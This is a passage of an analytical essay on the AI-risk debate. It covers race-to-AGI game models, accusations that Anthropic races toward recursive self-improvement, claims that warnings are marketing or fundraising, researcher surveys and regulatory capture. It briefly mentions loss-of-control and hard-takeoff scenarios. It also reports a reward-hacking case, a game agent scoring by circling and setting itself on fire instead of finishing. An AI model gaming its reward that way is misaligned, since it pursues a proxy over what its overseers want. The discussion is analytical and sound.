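Going from no precautions to full precautions costs a team one point of score. A lead of 0.2 therefore covers a fifth of that cost. With this lead, the result depends heavily on enmity:

| Enmity (e) | Value to the second team of the leader's safe AI | Leader's safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |

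In the middle row, suppose the leader tries a safety level of 0.7. Holding back is then worth 0.35 to the second team, while overtaking is worth almost 0.5, so it overtakes. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.4, where both options are worth 0.2 to the second team. The leader has the same skill and the same wish to avoid disaster in every row, but it takes more risk in some rows because its rival would mind losing more.

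The risk also depends on the size of the lead, which real teams can't choose freely. If two teams' capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, the model gives an overall risk of about 67% when enmity is 1 and about 42% when it is 0.5. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the risk rises to 83%. Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams often take more risks when they know more about one another's capabilities, which complicates the case for openness.

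These percentages are not forecasts. They come from a model in which the first AI settles everything, as in a hard takeoff, and only the winner's precautions matter. In the model, capability is fixed, extra precautions always slow a team down, both teams are equally hostile, and no outside authority can inspect or stop them. Someone who expects gradual progress, as Goertzel did for the years before AGI, will doubt that being slightly ahead matters so much.

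*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people behave this way when they compete. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave them faster progress and a higher immediate payoff, but it built up a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants chose it partly because they feared falling behind, partly in response to what their opponent did, and partly out of habits formed early in the game. Their appetite for risk alone could not explain these choices. The experiment supports the idea that competition itself makes people less careful. It provides less evidence about enmity, and participants risked only their own payoffs, while in the model a disaster hurts everyone.

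### What the model implies for both sides

The model doesn't account for the most common complaint in this dispute, that a developer's AI will kill everyone. An advocate who says this is claiming that the developer's safety level is close to zero. That isn't enmity in the model's sense, which concerns a rival's safe success. Armstrong and colleagues assume that teams agree about each other's safety levels, but real teams rarely do.

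The model can easily include this disagreement. Suppose the second team has the same values as the leader, so that enmity is 0, but thinks the leader is only half as likely to produce a safe AI as it really is. To the second team, holding back now seems to be worth half of s, while overtaking is still worth slightly less than s − 0.2. The leader has to lower its safety level to 0.4 to stay ahead, which makes the risk of disaster 60%. Distrust of the leader's competence therefore creates the same risk as dislike of its values did at an enmity of 0.5.

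When advocates who also build AI, or want to, tell other teams that nobody else can be trusted with it, they give those teams a reason to hurry, even if the warning is sincere. The warning may still be justified if the other team really is reckless, since it would then be better for a careful team to win. But each of two teams can believe that it is careful and the other is reckless, and at most one of them can be right.

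Developers also add to the danger when they treat every warning as an attack by a competitor. A developer who thinks the advocates would impose a terrible future has more reason to cut precautions than one who merely thinks they are mistaken. Similarly, a team that accepts Tyler's view that slowing down alone means losing will not slow down. People who favour racing treat the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they overestimate what the winner would gain and forget that racing makes their opponents more likely to race. If this is right, racing may be against a team's own interests, even ignoring the harm to others.

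The remedies Armstrong and colleagues suggest include building trust, sharing technologies or discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. They sum this up as "Friendly teams make friendly AIs." SIAI's support for OpenCog was a small step of this kind, whatever else it may have been. A campaign group with no AI project isn't one of these teams, but it can try to change the conditions of the race without winning it, for example by getting an outside authority to enforce precautions.

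### An advocate at the front of the race

Tyler's description of SIAI fits Anthropic in 2026 much better than it fitted SIAI. The company warns that AI could escape human control, sells some of the most capable AI in the world, and wants to stay ahead. Fortune (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, thought its employees knew how dangerous the technology was but were "locked in a race to get there first". In his account, they trusted themselves more than any competitor to build extremely powerful AI safely. SIAI's early supporters had also wanted to be first because they didn't trust anyone else.

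On 18 November 2026, many of the best-known AI-risk advocates publicly turned this charge against Anthropic. In *The MisAnthropic Statement*, they object that the company warns about recursively self-improving AI, which is AI that builds better AI, yet races to build it first. They also accuse it of using safety as a brand, quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and call on people to reject its attempt to gain power for the greater good. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement and released it the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

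The signatories include Nate Soares of MIRI, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety. Guillaume Verdon, who founded the e/acc movement, also signed. Supporters of e/acc want AI to develop as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, quotes Hendrycks as saying that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" but all see the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good. Such a company can be dangerous without ill will, because a team sure of its good intentions may see every rival's victory as a serious loss.

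Much of the evidence for the charge that Anthropic is racing toward recursive self-improvement comes from the company itself. Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) compares the company's warnings with its filing for the share sale. In September, Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement should be "pursued very carefully, if at all". Anthropic disclosed in the filing that Claude was writing more than 90% of its own code, and that the company might soon meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI. Tegmark accuses the company of showing one face to the public and another to investors, to whom it presents this work as a competitive advantage. But the filing is public and also describes the danger, so the evidence of a conflict between Anthropic's fears and its conduct is stronger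 than the evidence of deception.

Some of the signatories are also competitors. Igor Babuschkin helped found xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf is a co-founder of Hugging Face, which distributes open models. Anyone who distrusted SIAI's warnings because it had ambitions of its own has the same reason to question this statement, especially as it targets one company, Anthropic, and appeared just before Anthropic's share sale. But the signatories do acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and the main organisers sell no AI. If the aim was to frighten investors, it had little visible success, as the sale raised more than $81 billion, a record for an initial public offering.

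Advocates have another explanation for singling out Anthropic. Holly Elmore, the founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt advanced AI development, writes in *Anthropic delenda est* that the company does the same harm as every other developer of superintelligence, and further harm by spreading the idea that superintelligence can be safe as long as Anthropic builds it. She thinks Anthropic's reassurances make people too comfortable with AI, whereas Özkural objected to SIAI because he thought its warnings would drive funders away from the field.

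Anthropic had explained its reasons for building AI well before the statement. In *Claude’s Constitution*, which sets out what Anthropic wants its models to value, Askell and Carlsmith call the company's position "a calculated bet". They argue that if powerful AI is coming anyway, it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than developers who care less. Commercial success pays for research on the most advanced models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. After Coxon resigned, a spokesperson said in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* that Anthropic had always been open about AI's "unprecedented risks" and had some of the industry's strongest safeguards.

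Amodei gave a fuller defence in October, in a reply to the AI-safety advocate Nathan Calvin. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply. Calvin had listed signs that Anthropic was racing, including $500 billion of deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the end of its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't show that its systems were safe enough. Amodei answered that Anthropic's strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which one company shows that responsible development is possible and others have to match it, and that this works far better from the frontier. He called the computing deals ordinary business, defended the change to the pause commitment as necessary flexibility, and listed costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, such as strict safeguards against biological weapons and a refusal to sell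 to Chinese companies.

In the model, every team already wants to avoid a disaster, but the leader still cuts precautions when a rival is close behind. A new team that cares about safety is therefore one more competitor, and adding a competitor raises the risk when the teams know one another's capabilities. Anthropic's strategy can succeed only through something the model leaves out, such as persuading rivals to adopt better precautions, or through a lead large enough to give it time for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. CA23 also believes Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use its lead to pause for safety research, but expects that lead to be less than a month.

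Calvin also quoted a remark from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this and two other items on the list better. The remark accurately describes the second team's problem, but every company that believes this will refuse to come second. Joe Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic until late August, says in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that competition pushes all the leading companies, not only Anthropic, to spend too little on safety because the consequences of falling behind are too severe.

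In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (posting as So8res, 2026) takes a less certain position than the statement he signed. He is not sure whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he thinks that anyone who takes on this responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. Aguirre's version of this demand is that Anthropic should immediately stop work on recursive self-improvement and push for a binding law that makes its competitors stop too. Amodei also wants the leading developers to slow down, but Anthropic has not agreed to go first. In the model, a leader that stops alone lets the team behind it win, so Anthropic could grant Aguirre's request much more safely if the law came before the halt.

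## Whether the warnings are fundraising or marketing

SIAI depended on donations, and Anthropic depends on customers and investors, so either could profit from frightening people even if it had no wish to hold back a rival. Critics disagree about how this works, and only some of their explanations require anyone to lie. Some think that very worried people gather in organisations that then need the public to worry too. Others think that calling a product dangerous makes it sound powerful, or that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes.

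### Selection

Tyler made the fundraising charge to SIAI's supporters on LessWrong around 2010. The institute asked for money to help prevent the end of the world, and he said this appeal could work only if the world was at risk. He therefore expected SIAI to exaggerate, though he assumed its people were nice and sincere. He thought the people most likely to found such a group have extreme views about the risk, attract others with similar views, and then struggle to convince everybody else.

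He also thought that fear of the end of the world spreads easily whether or not the world is about to end. He said AI researchers such as Hugo de Garis and Kevin Warwick had used that fear to get attention before SIAI existed. He wanted someone to study how much alarm these social causes would produce alone, so that people could see how much they left unexplained.

Selection could mislead the public without anyone being dishonest. Suppose 1,000 people study the question, and 900 of them put the chance of catastrophe at 5% while the other 100 put it at 50%. The average is 9.5%. If only the worried hundred think it worth giving up their careers to raise the alarm, everyone at their new organisation will sincerely say 50%, and the public will hear a figure about five times the average. The hundred may still be right, and they may have studied the question most carefully.

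Public events can have the same effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard University with AI researchers who had answered a very similar question in 2023. Before the event, the audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a comparable loss of human power, was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. The gap is probably due in part to who chose to attend, but the questions were also worded slightly differently, and AI had advanced considerably since 2023.

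A LessWrong commenter who was involved with SIAI replied to Tyler that its people could earn five times as much elsewhere, and that sounding like a doomsday prophet is a poor way to gain status. The commenter added that the institute claimed only some chance of doom within a century, not that it was imminent, and thought the stakes made it worth studying. This is a good answer to a charge of greed, but a weaker one to Tyler's argument about selection, because low pay makes selection stronger when only very worried people will accept it. The same commenter also made the kind of sincere appeal for money that Tyler had described, arguing that SIAI did far more good than aid to Africa and couldn't hire the best researchers without donations.

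Another reader complained that Tyler had grouped SIAI with failed prophets for no particular reason, when he could as easily have grouped it with people who predicted a disaster and then worked hard to prevent it.

A donor can avoid much of this argument by judging the organisation's case instead of its members. Karnofsky did so in 2012, when GiveWell declined to recommend SIAI. To raise money, SIAI had to persuade donors both that AI was dangerous and that SIAI could make it safer. Karnofsky doubted the second claim most. He thought a "Friendly" superintelligence would still turn out badly more than 90% of the time, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. He also rejected the argument that a tiny chance of SIAI being right was reason enough to give, and noted that its leading members rejected it too. Yet he found existential risk a fairly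 promising area for philanthropy, so a donor could take the danger seriously without funding SIAI.

### Advertising

Since at least October 2025, Sacks has accused Anthropic of spreading fear. He wrote that month that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (2025). In August 2026, according to Fortune (2026), he was still saying that Amodei used fear of AI's risks to influence the government.

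Fear can also help a company sell its product. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to selected organisations and warned about its hacking abilities. All-In (2026), the podcast Sacks co-hosts, ran a segment that month on whether the decision was serious or a "marketing stunt". Altman, whose company competes with Anthropic, called it "clearly incredible marketing", according to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026). He compared it to telling people you have built a bomb and will sell them a shelter for $100 million.

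By September, Altman was issuing warnings too. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), by the Associated Press reporter Garance Burke, examined what he and Amodei stood to gain. Both companies were expected to sell shares at a time when investors were nervous, and the midterm elections were approaching. Experts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Burke also wrote that they had treated Coxon's resignation as an opportunity to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

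Burke's account shows that the companies had an interest in issuing these warnings, and the timing fits that interest. But the warnings also followed Coxon's resignation and the July attack on Hugging Face, so sincere people might well have spoken up in the same month.

The content of a warning is more informative. When a company says its model can find serious flaws in software, it also tells customers that the model is good at software. The claim can be both true and excellent advertising. When a company says it may lose control of its models, the commercial benefit is much less obvious, because most businesses want a product they can control. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet would make poor advertising. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that his warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives choose their words to sound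 sensible in the press. If he is right, some of them are understating their fears in public.

Company leaders' forecasts also give some evidence about hype. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. He found that superforecasters (people with outstanding records in predicting world events), the public and AI experts had all expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. People had accused Todd of believing the hype, so he had a reason to welcome this result. The result suggests that the companies have not greatly exaggerated how capable AI would become, but it does not show whether they exaggerate its danger.

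### Distraction from present harms

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different complaint to Burke. She said that a focus on unproven threats is more comfortable for Silicon Valley because it turns the conversation away from subjects such as data centres' effects on the environment, mass surveillance and war. She pointed out that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people.

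Her argument doesn't depend on bad faith, because an executive may sincerely fear extinction and still find it more comfortable to discuss than the military use of the company's models. It also doesn't apply to advocates such as SIAI, which had no product in 2010 and so had no harms of its own to hide.

Some academics make a similar case. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) ask whether existential risks from AI are "wishful worries", a term they borrow for problems it would be nice to have instead of the real ones. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers and found many bold claims with little support, and not much about infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They think this speculation makes it harder to regulate the harms AI does now. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, accuses research institutes close to the industry of helping to spread such speculation. He criticizes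 the computer scientist Stuart Russell for writing about engineers who might one day hand critical tasks to uncontrollable machines, but not acknowledging how widely people already deploy flawed and harmful ones.

A critic who says that one risk distracts from another needs evidence that attention to the first reduces attention to the second. Bareis and colleagues show what is neglected in the 81 papers they reviewed, but not what regulators would have done if nobody had written those papers. They also left out blogs and books, where they acknowledge that much of the debate takes place.

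Experts don't seem to treat the two kinds of risk as alternatives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competition, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information. Even with practical precautions, they gave five risks, including environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment, a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, a threshold far below extinction. In a 2023 survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), more than half of AI researchers thought that misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality each deserved substantial or extreme concern.

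These results show that a person can worry about both, but Shoker could still be right about newspapers and legislatures, which have limited time. Her case is weakest where the subjects overlap. For example, Burke's list of neglected subjects includes uncontrolled hacking by AI systems, and advocates cite the same incidents as early signs of the loss of control they fear.

### Warnings from people with less to gain

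The blogger Scott Alexander replied to all these charges in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (October 2026), calling the talk of hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the big companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be incredibly stupid.

Alexander's examples include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Both began warning the public in 2023. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions too. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to start a nonprofit that works on AI alignment.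 In September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

Giving up money is better evidence of sincerity than writing an essay, because someone who had invented the fear to get rich would keep the money. But some of these people had other interests. Kokotajlo and Christiano both founded nonprofits concerned with the danger, so Tyler's argument about who starts such groups is relevant to them. Alexander also says Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out.

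Many people who still have a stake in the industry have also spoken up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. Slower development could reduce the value of their shares. But signing required little sacrifice, and they did not ask their own employers to stop first.

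Alexander cites a 62-page conversation from October 2013 in which Amodei, Yudkowsky and others discussed MIRI's strategy and the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. At the time, Amodei had no job in the technology industry, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, when Amodei worked on safety at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they could cooperate. An AI company was paying him by then, so the 2013 conversation is better evidence that his warnings are not marketing.

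### What AI researchers say

Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, whom he describes as mostly academics without company affiliations. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or cause a similarly severe and lasting loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. The survey is part of a series that Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research organisation, began in 2016. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey methods, she describes the 2023 survey in detail and says the others were very similar.

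In 2023 Grace's team at AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues. They reached 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. The invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and the team paid people to take part. Respondents received one of several versions of the extinction question. One asked about future AI advances in general, while another asked only about the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% for most versions and 10% for one. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, so "more than half" in 2024 could reflect a small rise in concern or the wording of the question. The question also covered outcomes in which people survive without any power over their future, so none of these figures is the chance that everyone dies.

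The survey's main weakness is that 85% of the people contacted did not reply. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano asked how much this might bias the results, and considered a case in which worried researchers were three times as likely to respond as the others. In that case, if 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance, the share among all the researchers contacted would be about 18%, and if 50% did, it would be 25%.

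Grace's best evidence against a bias this large is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. People who barely think about a subject are unlikely to answer a survey because they care about it. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in these social effects. Committed advocates are therefore unlikely to have produced the 5% median, but this evidence does less to support Alexander's figure for people above 10%.

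AI Impacts has ties to the AI safety community, so readers could question its motives too. Grace replies that funding for this work has been easy to find, and that it would be odd to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias if the aim were to please funders with a biased result. Readers can examine the survey's questions and response rate for themselves. Grace also says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. But the forecasts do disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction.

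The survey supports Alexander on one point and Tyler on another. In 2023, researchers in universities and in industry both gave medians of at least 5%, so the concern is not confined to people who sell AI. This doesn't prove that both groups are equally worried. But the best-known advocates are far more worried than the typical researcher. Kokotajlo gives about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, and Christiano once put the chance of doom soon after human-level AI at 50%. Tyler predicted this when he said people with extreme views lead the groups that warn. Selection probably affects the researchers too, since someone who expects AI to end the world may choose another career.

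Opinion may have shifted since 2024. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

### What an early warning can prove

Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating a probability on evidence, shows how much a record like Amodei's should count. Suppose a company leader who warns of catastrophe either invented the fear for business reasons, is sincere but mentions the fear mainly when it helps the company, or is sincere and mentions it whether or not it helps. A reader then learns that the leader gave the same warning years before having any financial stake.

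All the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a sincere person has a 40% chance of having left such a record, because many worried people never wrote anything down, and someone who invented the fear later has a 2% chance of having left one by coincidence. To update, the reader multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding chance of finding a record, then divides each result by their total (0.01 + 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.21).

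| Description of the leader | Starting probability | Chance of an early record | Probability after finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented the fear | 50% | 2% | 4.8% |
| Sincere, but uses it selectively | 25% | 40% | 47.6% |
| Sincere, and speaks up regardless | 25% | 40% | 47.6% |

The record makes invention very unlikely, but the two sincere descriptions remain equally likely, because both kinds of leader would have left the same record. Selective use is now almost twice as likely as it was at the start. Even a reader who started 90% sure of invention, and divided the other 10% equally, would end at about 31%. Alexander's evidence from 2013 is therefore good evidence against the claim that Amodei made up his fear to sell Claude. It can't show that Anthropic now chooses its warnings without thinking about customers or investors. It also fits Tyler's account, in which people who were already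 alarmed go on to found the organisation.

To detect selective use of warnings, a reader would need to compare what a company says when a warning is profitable with what it says when the same warning hurts its business. OpenAI's pause in training is evidence of this kind, if the delay really hurt the company. Burke's evidence about the share sales is also relevant, but it would be stronger if the companies had stopped warning of the danger when they had nothing to sell.

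The sincerity of a warning is also only limited evidence that the danger is serious. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and that a well-informed expert is twice as likely to be worried if it is serious as if it isn't. If the reader is certain that one expert's worry is sincere, the estimate rises to about 18%. If the expert invented the worry and would have expressed it whether or not the danger was serious, the estimate stays at 10%. A thousand worried experts don't each double the odds, because many of them have read the same arguments and could share the same mistake.

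If people warn about AI risk to raise money or sell products, that is a reason to stop relying on their word, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. Companies that make smoke alarms, for example, profit from the fear of fire, which is a real danger.

### Critics with money at stake

The same test applies to people who call the warnings marketing. Sacks is a venture capitalist, Huang sells the chips that AI developers need, and Altman was talking about a competitor's product when he joked about the bomb shelter. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion, as Alexander notes in a parenthesis. Alexander's remark is the same sort of argument from motive that his essay sets out to refute. If LeCun held his opinion before he had a financial stake in AI, the calculation counts against the charge that he invented it, just as it does for Amodei.

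Some critics have no record of opinions from before they had a stake in AGI. Goertzel, for example, has been trying to build it for as long as the dispute has lasted. Readers can still give extra weight to what he says against his own interest, such as his admission that nobody can be certain AGI won't lead to human extinction.

Selection also affects who becomes a developer. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone rarely start companies to build it faster, so those who do will tend to have low estimates of the risk and to attract investors and staff who agree with them. Investors then fund people who are confident, much as SIAI's donors funded people who were alarmed. The founders of Mechanize may sincerely believe their reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, but a poll of people like them would be no better a guide to the danger than a poll of MIRI's staff.

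## Whether safety rules serve the firms that ask for them

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture make one of two opposite complaints. Sacks says Anthropic wants strict rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Many risk advocates now say it wants weak rules, which would protect it from stricter ones. Evidence for one complaint often counts against the other, so the details of particular bills matter more than the fact that a company asked for regulation.

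### How a firm can gain from a rule that binds it

The economist George Stigler, who did much to develop the idea of regulatory capture, argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation themselves. An industry can shape a rule while legislators are writing it, or later, when the officials who enforce it come to depend on that industry for information or for their next job.

Economists use the phrase "raising rivals' costs" for a narrower strategy. A firm can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Suppose a safety rule costs every AI developer $5 million a year for tests and reports, whatever its size. That is 0.05% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 billion and half of revenue for one that takes in $10 million. Legislators can reverse the effect by exempting firms with revenue of $500 million or less:

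| Annual revenue | Share spent on compliance, no exemption | Share with the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0% |
| $400 million | 1.25% | 0% |
| $600 million | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The heaviest burden now falls on firms just above the threshold, which also have to compete with exempt firms just below it.

With the exemption, the large firm pays $5 million to comply with the rule and eliminates no rivals. Even without the exemption, it has to win a lot of business to come out ahead. If the $10 million firm closes and the large firm takes over all its sales, keeping 30% as profit, the large firm gains $3 million a year but pays $5 million to comply. If 50 such rivals closed, it would gain $150 million. The strategy therefore makes sense against many small rivals, or against one that might grow large.

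Compliance also burdens companies in ways that aren't financial. A rule that requires what a company already does hardly affects that company, but it may slow down a competitor of the same size. Some rules also favour one way of distributing AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off, but a company that lets people download its model can't recall their copies. Anthropic could therefore easily comply with a rule that developers must be able to shut down every copy of a model, while a developer of open models couldn't comply at all, whatever their revenues.

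In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, described how sincere and self-interested people can back the same rule. His example was the laws in the American South that banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to reward them.

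The Baptists would have wanted the police to arrest bootleggers too, so the bootleggers' support for the law gave the Baptists a reason to read it closely. An AI company can be both Baptist and bootlegger, fearing a catastrophe while also wanting to protect its profits. The most informative parts of a bill are therefore the ones that a company afraid of catastrophe would write differently from a company afraid for its profits.

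### The charge in 2023 and 2024

Andreessen applied Yandle's terms to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists were people who sincerely believed in the danger, and his bootleggers were chief executives who hoped for a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from startups and open-source competitors. Altman had given some grounds for this accusation a month earlier, when he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI systems.

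That October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, said that large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction to get rules that would hurt open-source AI. LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of lobbying for regulatory capture. The accusers also had interests at stake, since Andreessen and Ng invested in startups and Meta was giving its models away.

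OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a strict AI safety bill in California in 2024, which is some evidence against the claim that big companies want such rules to keep competitors out. The bill, state senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write safety plans, hire auditors and be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

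Anthropic took a middle position. It asked legislators for amendments, including one to scale back enforcement before any harm had occurred, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Amodei later told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" because the field was moving so fast that precise, mandatory tests would soon be outdated.

Amodei gave a much longer account on 7 December 2026, in a reply to a critic who campaigns for strong AI rules. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 published a translation in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). Amodei recalled spending hours a day on SB 1047 for several weeks while running a company of 500 people. He read the economics of capture to see whether the accusation was sound, and concluded that capture does happen in some industries but that the way critics apply the idea to AI makes almost no sense. He thought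 Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral, so he drafted alternatives and tried to soften the industry's opposition. By his account he nearly succeeded, but the other companies found even the amended bill too strict. He also said an investor had made mafia-style threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

Amodei is describing his own motives, so his account deserves some caution. But the opposition of OpenAI, Google and Meta is on the public record, and it is a serious problem for Andreessen's theory, because he expected these firms to gain from strict rules and they fought them. Anthropic's conduct fits a more ordinary mix of motives, since it wanted a law but also wanted that law to give the state less power over companies like itself.

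### The clash of October 2025

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set off the best-known exchange about regulatory capture with a talk in Berkeley, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". In the version printed in *Import AI 431* (Clark, 2025), he compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom, then turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. But when people turn on the light with AI, he said, they find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He accused some people of spending enormous sums to persuade the public that the creature is only a tool.

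Clark expected AI to advance very far and was optimistic that people could align it, but he also said he was "deeply afraid" and gave his reasons. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, had written about an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game. It scored more by driving in circles and repeatedly setting itself on fire than it would have by finishing the race. Clark thought a language model trained to be helpful posed the same problem, since its training also rewards something that only approximates what people want. Anthropic's newest model, Sonnet 4.5, showed more signs of awareness of its own situation than earlier ones. AI was also starting to write parts of the tools and training systems for its successors.

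His policy advice was mostly about listening and disclosure. He urged people to force companies like his to share data about jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health, and publish details about misaligned systems. But he also wanted to tell many more people about the industry's worries, and said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things".

On 14 October Sacks replied to Clark with his accusation of fear-mongering and regulatory capture. He added, as Pietsch reported, that Anthropic was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using its influence in California to impose AI laws on the whole country, according to *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025).

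Clark's essay supports half of Sacks's charge. Clark did want to spread alarm, and he expected it to make stronger laws possible. But the essay doesn't propose any rule that Anthropic could follow and a startup couldn't, and its demands for disclosure start with companies like Anthropic. To support the other half, Sacks would have to point to a law that favors Anthropic over startups.

Clark called the attack "perplexing". The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports his argument that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry. He compared disclosure to the labels on food and medicine. He said he would have preferred a national standard, and that Anthropic had supported a California law only because Congress was slow. He feared that a lack of such rules would lead to a harsher reaction later, like the one that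 had restricted nuclear power.

Amodei answered on 21 October with a statement that stressed common ground. He wrote that AI should be "a matter of policy over politics", as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports, and that Anthropic and the administration wanted the same thing. He endorsed Vice President JD Vance's remarks about AI's benefits and noted that Anthropic had publicly praised some of Trump's executive orders, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025). This doesn't answer the accusation of capture, since a company can seek capture while agreeing with the White House on other subjects. He gave KQED a more relevant answer about California's law, which treats large and small companies differently: "We don't want to stifle competition or even just be accused of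 stifling competition."

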